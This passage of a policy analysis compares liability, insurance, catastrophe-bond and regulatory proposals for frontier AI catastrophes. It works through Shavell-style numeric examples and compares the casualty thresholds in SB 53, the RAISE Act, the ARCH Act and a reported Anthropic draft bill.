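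This reply works only if the cap exceeds what the developer could pay without it, and AI companies have grown enormously since 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* A company could not pay out its full valuation, because its shares would lose much of their value after a catastrophe. But a cap of $200 billion might now protect the richest developers from damages they could afford.

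Trout would make insurance compulsory partly because of the "winner's curse", in which the developers that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay according to someone else's estimate. Compulsory cover also prevents safer developers from opting out, leaving insurers with the riskiest customers and driving up premiums.

### Insurers as inspectors

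Insurers cannot price very rare disasters from past claims. Trout expects them to study how an AI disaster could happen and to monitor developers closely, as American Nuclear Insurers does when it sends engineers to reactors.

Insurers often hesitate to pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, because their competitors benefit too. Trout thinks this problem would disappear for AI, since the possible losses are so large that insurers would have to combine into a single pool. A pool without competitors might overcharge, so he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers.

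The nuclear industry has a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When managers at one company ignored warnings from the institute, it took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more cautious. Insurers care about the claims they may have to pay, so their influence depends on tort law, and they have little reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace to a particular company. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation, but he thinks insurers' research would make it easier to regulate well.

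### Losses too large to insure

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for disasters that no insurer could cover. Developers of models above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses. Trout criticises the fees that reactor operators paid for government cover under Price-Anderson because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

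The AI fee would instead depend on estimated risk. Each year the government would ask experts, including the developers, questions such as how likely a model of a given size was to cause a particular disaster. The experts would also predict how others would answer. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too.

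Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout proposes recruiting mostly independent experts for the survey and ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But rewarding honest answers doesn't make the experts better informed, so if they are all guessing, the survey's estimate will also be a guess. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

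The fees would help pay for safety research, which benefits every developer and which each would therefore prefer others to fund. Under a matching formula called quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers consider useful, but developers could abuse it by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

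Renee Henson, who also argues for strict liability for AI, proposes another plan based on Price-Anderson in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Her examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars, so her plan addresses accidents that are more ordinary than those in Trout's. She too proposes a pricing model and government oversight, to compensate victims while the technology develops.

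*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that private companies pay the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government pay the rest. In return for promising in advance to pay, the government could demand better security, more transparency or contributions to its costs. It would have much less bargaining power after a disaster, when victims would need money immediately. The proposal goes further than the current nuclear scheme for large reactors, under which Congress has promised only to consider paying losses above the cap.

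It is not obvious that taxpayers should carry this risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments can justify compensation schemes for vaccines by the public benefit of vaccination, but that many uses of AI have no comparable justification. A fee based on the risk would partly answer this objection, but it is unclear whether anyone could calculate one.

### Making competitors or investors pay

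Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would be responsible for the remainder before the state was. Each would pay in proportion to its "riskiness". If a disaster cost $90 billion and the responsible company could pay $50 billion, a competitor with a quarter of the other developers' total riskiness would owe $10 billion of the remaining $40 billion.

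Companies would then have a reason to watch one another. They might share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charges safer members lower premiums. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption in case competition law discourages such agreements.

Normally the responsible company would have to spend all its own money before its competitors paid anything. This is stricter than Price-Anderson, under which the owner of the failed reactor contributes the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Friedman would consider exceptions, for instance if bankruptcy might let a less scrupulous company buy the responsible company's technology. The competitors' payments could then be loans that the responsible company had to repay.

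Friedman's measure of riskiness is less convincing. He suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer could cut its share by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards. Trout found the same flaw in the nuclear fees.

Investors could also carry some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards compensation.

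The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Because the estimate is so uncertain, investors would demand four to six times that on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure equals the liability insurance for one American reactor site. The proposal treats this as a starting point and suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

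A developer with better safety practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay a lower coupon. The index does not exist yet, but its designers could draw on the work of organisations that already test frontier models. The bonds would also need a clear trigger for payment. A court judgment would be accurate but slow, so payment could instead follow a measurable event, provided that the event reliably indicated a catastrophe.

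| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays next | What remains for victims or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | The developer's compulsory insurance | The developer up to the cap; a government scheme for uninsurable disasters | Losses outside both schemes |
| Henson | Government-backed insurance | The government, as backer | Losses that the scheme excludes |
| Friedman | The responsible developer | Other frontier developers | Losses that the whole industry cannot pay |
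| Catastrophe bonds | Investors in the bonds | The developer, if it is liable | Losses that the developer cannot pay |

### What insurers cover now

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and most are moving away from covering AI. Older business policies generally cover AI without mentioning it, because insurers wrote them before generative AI became common. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. An approved exclusion lets an insurer remove the cover when a customer renews.

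A small specialist market for AI insurance is also growing. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. These specialist products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

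In 1957, the first reactor companies could buy $60 million of insurance, worth roughly $700 million today. The largest limit on specialist AI insurance is lower, at $50 million. If Trout's cap were as low as $20 billion, a developer would need 400 times the $50 million limit.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes among its criteria for insurability that losses occur by chance, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that both sides find the premium acceptable. Trout's cap would supply the limit. It would do less to solve another problem CSIS identifies, that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether their safety controls exist. Thousands of customers may also depend on the same model, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

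CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed independent inspectors to give insurers better information. It also wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop like the one in the Price-Anderson Act and introduce it in stages. Collecting better information first makes sense, because a government that promised to pay before anyone could assess the risk would have little basis for deciding what to charge.

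### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Trout responds to the lack of loss data by arguing that nuclear insurers also began without an accident record and learned to estimate risk from the causes of accidents. But engineers can break a reactor down into pumps, valves and pipes and estimate how often each will fail, while nobody can yet analyse an AI model's behaviour this way. Insurers could still test models and inspect security, but their prices would depend much more on judgment. According to the bond proposal, even a failed sale would be informative, since it would suggest that investors considered the danger greater than developers had assumed. A failed sale might equally mean that investors did not understand the risk, or did not want to lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell.

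An AI disaster may also involve more parties than a reactor accident. Exclusive liability settles whom the victims should sue, but they still have to prove that the model caused the harm. It also lets other businesses, even careless ones, avoid liability. Trout thinks users will matter less as models become more autonomous. That reply is reasonable when a model acts on its own, but weak when a criminal uses one to plan an attack. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held the first developer liable.

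Liability is also harder to settle across national borders. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unclear. Countries also differ in how much compensation they award and how well their courts and insurers work. Nuclear treaties deal with some of these problems by specifying in advance who is liable. Tran considers an international fund for AI but does not propose a specific design, because countries competing over AI may not agree to one.

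The small number of AI developers is another weakness. Price-Anderson spreads its charge of up to $15.8 billion over 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would each have to pay about $3.2 billion to raise the same amount. The largest could probably afford that, but a disaster might also drive away their customers and investors just as the payment came due. Friedman hopes shared liability would make competitors cooperate on safety. Trout likewise points to the nuclear industry, where companies knew that one accident could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have the same reason to cooperate, but they compete much more directly and keep their methods secret from one another.

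None of the proposals deals fully with published weights, which other people can keep using for years after the developer's insurance or bond has expired. Trout's government fee comes closest because the developer pays it for each training run, before any copies exist. But the fee would have to depend on whether the developer intended to publish the weights to reflect the danger properly.

### A liability shield without a fund: Illinois SB 3444

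In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have limited liability without an insurance or compensation fund requirement. He presented the bill to a Senate subcommittee as an initiative of OpenAI, according to the journalist Camryn Cutinello.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill's liability shield would therefore probably not have covered a power-grid attack directed by human hackers.

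The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed the protocol until the model's release, and published a report summarising its risk assessments. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but the bill set no standard for their quality. A developer did not have to publish either document if it could not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also meet the bill's conditions by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

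The bill would have protected developers that met its conditions from liability for negligence once the harm was large enough. If such a developer's negligence let its model cause a chemical attack, the victims' families could have sued it if 99 people died but not if 100 did. The bill did not protect the other companies involved, so victims might have sued a business that used the model while the developer paid nothing. Trout's scheme would instead hold the developer liable and protect the other companies.

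Price-Anderson also protects companies, but its fund would cover a $10 billion reactor accident in full. Under SB 3444, victims of an AI disaster of that size would have received nothing from a qualifying developer. The guaranteed fund helped the nuclear liability cap survive in the Supreme Court. SB 3444 had no such fund and offered only the possibility that published safety plans would make a disaster less likely.

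OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior told Munis that it set the bar "very low", because proving a developer acted intentionally would be very hard. Gabriel Weil called it "pretty indefensible".

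In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield, Transformer reported. OpenAI said it had backed the bill because it would contribute to common safety standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the bill began as an OpenAI initiative.

The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the committee deadline before the bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then both endorsed a competing bill, SB 315, which became the state's audit law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Amendments made clear that SB 315 creates no civil liability, according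 to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Victims of an AI disaster in Illinois can therefore still sue for negligence, but they have no fund to draw on if the developer cannot pay.

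## How much safety each liability rule would induce

A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell developed much of the economic theory on this problem, which assumes that a company compares the cost of each precaution with the damages it expects to avoid. Real managers are less consistent, as Buncefield showed, but the theory can still show whether each rule gives them more or less reason to take precautions.

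### When the company can pay

Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) starts with a company that can pay for any harm it causes. If the company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the expected total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

The best level of care minimizes the sum of what a company spends on care and the average cost of the harm it causes. Under strict liability the company pays both, so it chooses that level. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if it spent less on care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets the standard at the best level, the company meets it, because falling short would cost more on average.

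Strict liability and negligence therefore produce the same care, but negligence requires the court to know more. Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the company did. Negligence gives people no reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe, such as glancing in the mirror while driving.

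The rules also differ in how much of a dangerous activity people undertake, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a car trip is worth $5 to the driver, careful driving costs $3 in time and effort, and the trip still causes an average of $4 in harm to pedestrians. The total cost to society is $7, more than the trip is worth, so the driver should stay at home. Under negligence, a careful driver bears only the $3 and makes the trip. Under strict liability, the driver also expects to pay the $4 in damages and stays at home. For businesses, the effect works through prices, so if taxi fares leave out the harm to pedestrians, people take too many taxis.

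Strict liability has its own weakness when victims also affect the risk. For example, pedestrians who are sure of compensation if a car hits them have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can lead both injurers and victims to the efficient level of activity. This limit hardly matters for an engineered pandemic, which victims can do little to avoid, but it matters more for a cyberattack on a company that chose to connect its machinery to the internet.

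### When the company cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000. Under strict liability, such a person takes too little care and enters dangerous activities too readily. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

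Negligence can induce more care than strict liability when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. A company that meets the negligence standard escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes liability less likely. But if the company's assets are small enough, it will ignore the standard and take only as much care as it would under strict liability.

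Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue for negligence in frontier AI. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less harmful release. Under negligence, that choice might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer's lawyers could tell its managers that good safety practice offers some protection against bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

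### Four levels of spending on safety

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples has enough numbers to test this argument. A developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can spend nothing on safety or choose one of three programmes. Ramakrishnan gives only the costs and risks, so the arithmetic below is not his. It assumes that the developer cares only about its average cost, and that victims of a disaster always sue and can prove the model caused the harm.

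| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected cost ($ million) | Developer's expected cost under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The basic programme costs society $10 million plus 1% of $200 billion, but it costs the developer only $10 million plus 1% of the $5 billion it could lose. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, because moving to the comprehensive programme would cost it another $190 million and reduce its expected liability by only $45 million.

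Under negligence, the result depends on the standard. We assume for now that courts always judge correctly whether a developer has met it. If the standard is the advanced programme, the developer meets it, because doing so costs $50 million and leaves it owing nothing, while the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million. If the standard is the comprehensive programme, compliance costs $200 million, so the developer runs the basic programme and accepts liability if disaster strikes. The comprehensive standard is the right one for society, but it produces less safety than the advanced standard, which is too lenient.

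Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. The numbers support this only for the advanced programme. He adds that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. But even the most accurate court could not make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for this developer, because it can always keep its expected cost down to $60 million.

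The obstacle is the developer's small assets. It would need more than $30 billion before meeting the higher standard became cheaper than running the advanced programme and risking liability:

$50 million + 0.5% × $30 billion = $200 million

Under strict liability, a developer would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $37.5 billion. At this standard, the advantage of negligence that Shavell describes applies only to developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

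Court errors could remove even the incentive to run the advanced programme. Suppose a jury would certainly find the basic programme negligent and might find the advanced one negligent too. The advanced programme would then be cheaper only if the developer expected less than a 40% chance of losing in court with it. Jurors who had seen $200 billion of damage might be hard to convince that any developer had been careful.

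Negligence can also produce less safety than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer with $40 billion would choose the comprehensive programme because its expected cost is $240 million, compared with $250 million for the advanced programme. Under negligence, the developer could adopt only the advanced programme if that was all courts required. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, likewise conclude, contrary to the earlier literature, that negligence may perform worse than, as well as, or better than strict liability.

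*On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money rather than effort. Shavell's survey explains one way money matters. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on safety costs slightly less than it appears to. In this example, bankruptcy is so unlikely that the effect lowers the developer's expected cost by at most $250,000 for any programme and does not change its choice.

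The leading AI developers are now worth far more than $5 billion, so liability for this harm might make them choose the comprehensive programme. But the same problem would arise with a larger harm. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a model could cause that much damage, and spending another $1 billion would halve the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society would save $8 billion on average. A developer with $100 billion to lose would save only $50 million on average, so it would not spend the money.

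### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause also has little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for damages he could not have paid himself. Compulsory insurance makes him bear that cost. If the insurer can observe how careful he is and bases the premium on it, he also has a reason to take more care.

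In the AI example, suppose the law requires the developer to carry a set amount of insurance and caps its liability at that amount, as Trout's scheme would. Suppose also that the insurer knows which programme the developer runs and charges what it expects to pay out. The table shows the developer's total cost, which is the cost of the programme plus the premium, in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | $10 billion of cover | $40 billion of cover | $200 billion of cover |
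|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 110 | 410 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 100 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 210 | 240 | 400 |

The advanced programme becomes the cheapest once cover exceeds $8 billion, and the comprehensive one above $37.5 billion. At those amounts the costs of the competing programmes are equal:

$10 million + 1% × $8 billion = $50 million + 0.5% × $8 billion = $90 million

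$50 million + 0.5% × $37.5 billion = $200 million + 0.1% × $37.5 billion = $237.5 million

Without the cap, the developer's own $5 billion would also be at risk, and the thresholds would fall to roughly $3 billion and $32.5 billion of cover. Compulsory insurance could therefore produce the best level of safety even if it covered less than a fifth of the possible harm. But even $8 billion is 160 times the limit of the largest specialist AI policies.

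The premium must also depend on which programme the developer runs. If the insurer could not tell, it would charge the same for all of them, and a fully insured developer would save money by running none. The risk would then be 2%, twice that of an uninsured developer under strict liability. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy. It might neglect staff training that its insurer cannot see, though it would have paid for the training if its own money had been at stake.

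Paying the premium also leaves a company with less to lose, as Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). He concludes that if insurers cannot observe how much care a company takes, requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may be better. That would shut out some small companies whose work does more good than harm.

### What a regulator would have to know

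A regulator could instead make the comprehensive programme a condition of releasing the model. The developer would have to spend the $200 million before any harm occurred, so its inability to pay for the catastrophe would no longer matter.

The regulator would need to know what each programme costs, how far it reduces the risk and how bad the catastrophe would be. In this example, its estimates could be badly wrong and it would still make the right choice. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points more, which is worth $800 million. It would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only 0.08 points more, a fifth as much. But estimates of AI risks can differ by much more than a factor of five. In the earlier example of a filter against biological weapons, the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of its benefit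 differed by a factor of about 4,500.

The regulator would also have to check that the developer was running the programme. Secretly running the basic one would save the developer $145 million on average under strict liability. To deter this, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed $145 million. A developer with $10 billion of revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, so about a one-in-two chance of paying the maximum would be enough. The $1 million that California can charge for a violation would be too little even if the state caught the developer every time. The comparison is hypothetical because neither law requires such a programme.

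Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But developers can't pay for a catastrophe, and harm is difficult to trace to a particular model, both of which favour regulation.

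Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation, because regulators make mistakes and lawsuits deter too little. If a regulator mistakenly required only the advanced programme, $40 billion of compulsory, accurately priced insurance would still lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme.

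A government could also charge a fee equal to the expected harm, as Trout proposes for training runs. The fee would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. A developer with $5 billion could pay either fee, though it could not pay for the catastrophe itself. But the government would need to estimate the risk as accurately as an insurer would.

### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release

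Even with the best safety programme, the model may not be worth releasing. With the comprehensive programme, the release still costs society $400 million on average. If the release would earn the developer $300 million, and we leave aside any benefits to others, the developer should hold the model back.

A regulator that required only the programme would not stop the developer from releasing the model. Even under strict liability, the developer would bear only $205 million of the $400 million cost and would go ahead. A negligence rule would not stop the release either if the court examined only the precautions. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover at an accurate price, it would bear the full cost and hold the model back. Strict liability therefore loses most of its advantage in limiting dangerous activities in a catastrophe, unless developers must also carry insurance.

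The amount of safety a negligence rule would induce depends on whether courts can treat a release as careless in itself, which Weil and Ramakrishnan dispute, as discussed earlier. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts seldom examine comparable choices in driving cases. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury hold him liable for that choice.

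Ramakrishnan thinks courts would treat the release of a dangerous model differently from a scenic drive. A lawyer could describe the release either as doing too much of a risky activity or as doing it carelessly, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. Social norms permit a scenic drive, but they don't permit releasing a system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour, even if nobody knows how to prevent that behaviour. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without distinguishing the level of care from the amount of activity.

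However, Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this kind before they reach a jury. Shavell's survey suggests that courts usually focus on precautions because they would struggle to work out the right amount of an activity. In the example, the court would have to weigh the $300 million gain against the $400 million cost, which is much harder than checking whether the developer ran a standard test.

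Ramakrishnan has the better argument about a single release that was obviously dangerous, but the economic argument for strict liability is stronger when the danger comes from many releases. If a developer releases ten models, each with an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. Each release might look reasonable on its own, and a jury considering one accident is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have released fewer models.

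### Testing and disclosure

The calculations so far assume the risks are known, but someone has to discover them. Ramakrishnan is concerned that lawsuits discourage developers from looking, because victims could use the findings against them. The record of a test that reveals a danger may help victims prove what caused their injuries. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, and courts could then add punitive damages, which punish reckless or malicious conduct.

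Makers of chemicals and cars have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan says no comparable regime exists for AI. This is now somewhat overstated, since the EU and three American states require large developers to report on their risk assessments. But those laws let developers decide much of what to test.

Strict liability would still give developers a reason to avoid creating evidence of carelessness, because that evidence could increase the damages. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives them a stronger reason to avoid creating evidence of causation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model an attacker used.

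Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a hosted model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the logs give victims an 80% chance of proving it. Publishing the weights doubles the risk to 2% but cuts the chance of proof to 20%. For a developer with $5 billion, the expected liability under strict liability is

hosted: 1% × 80% × $5 billion = $40 million

published: 2% × 20% × $5 billion = $20 million

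Publication is the more dangerous form of release, but it is cheaper for the developer. Under negligence, if a court considered hosting reasonable and publication careless, hosting would cost the developer nothing in damages, while publication would still cost $20 million. The developer would then have an incentive to choose hosting.

A negligence rule also rewards some testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company cites in its defence a public scorecard that it says shows the model passed its safety tests. But a company that expects to use its results this way has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass. Courts may also accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, which makes a record of a failed test even more damaging.

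If companies escape some of the claims they should pay, economists usually recommend raising the damages in the others. Shavell's survey explains that a company held liable in only one case out of four should pay four times the harm. That does not work for a company that cannot pay even for the harm itself.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He doubts that such measures would be enough, because a developer that already expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose from extra damages and might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore also wants independent inspectors with legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks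 before anyone is harmed.

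## Where AI laws separate catastrophes from ordinary harm

An inspector also has to know which dangers to look for. Most of the recent laws and bills on frontier AI focus on catastrophes, and several define a catastrophe by a number of casualties or an amount of damage. Their thresholds are fairly similar, but the legal consequences of crossing them differ widely.

### What each threshold triggers

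| Law or proposal | Catastrophe threshold | What counts towards it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | One incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control | Duties to plan, publish and report |
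| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California's | The same as in California | Similar duties, from January 2027 |
| ARCH Act (model bill for states) | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any type of failure; casualties and damage can add up over twelve months | Strict liability to victims |
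| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control | A power to ask a judge to block the model |

New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments replaced this with California's figure. Illinois's failed SB 3444 would instead have used a threshold of 100 to shield developers from liability.

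California, New York and Anthropic's draft set their casualty threshold at more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined. The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries separately, so a disaster with 99 deaths and 499 injuries would fall below both limits. It would still qualify if it disrupted critical infrastructure or caused over $1 billion in damage.

The ARCH Act applies only after the harm has happened, whereas the other three thresholds describe a risk. Under Anthropic's draft, a near miss could help the government show what a model can do, but it would give nobody a claim under the ARCH Act.

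HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and Anthropic's draft a foreseeable and imminent one. Nobody can predict whether a model would kill 40 people or 60, so disputes under the draft would probably depend on how likely and how imminent the danger was, and the 50-death threshold would be little help in settling them.

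Only the ARCH Act adds up separate deaths, and it counts them across all the models a developer controls. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and each has a 1 in 5 million chance a year of dying because of it. The chatbot would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, enough to make the developer strictly liable. Yet each user's risk would be a fifth of the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

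A claim that depends on such a total would be hard to bring. A family bereaved by the fortieth death of the year could not know whether the total would reach 100. The Future of Life Institute allows claimants six years from discovering the injury, so the family could wait, but it might then have to prove that the developer's models had also caused the deaths of 99 strangers.

The bill's infrastructure test sets no numerical threshold, so courts would have to decide whether, for example, a two-hour power cut is a "significant disruption". A state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but that limit would not apply if the violation involved infrastructure.

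### The reported Anthropic draft

Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk above the threshold would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

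The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because over the summer export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after what Politico described as a whirlwind series of phone calls between officials and company executives.

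The court procedure drew more criticism than the numbers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

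The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". The company promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see become law.

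TechSpot mocked the threshold by suggesting that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths weren't a problem. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that a threshold for blocking a model does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. He is right as long as other laws deal with those harms. Anthropic's draft would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place but replace state incident-reporting rules with a federal reporting duty.

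### Other federal proposals

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, based on their June draft. It too focuses on catastrophic risk and would override state laws on frontier AI. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it would require evaluators to be licensed, and critics consider its power to stop a dangerous model stronger. Trahan's office said the June version would require developers to report safety incidents to both federal and state regulators and would allow the Commerce Department to set minimum standards by rule.

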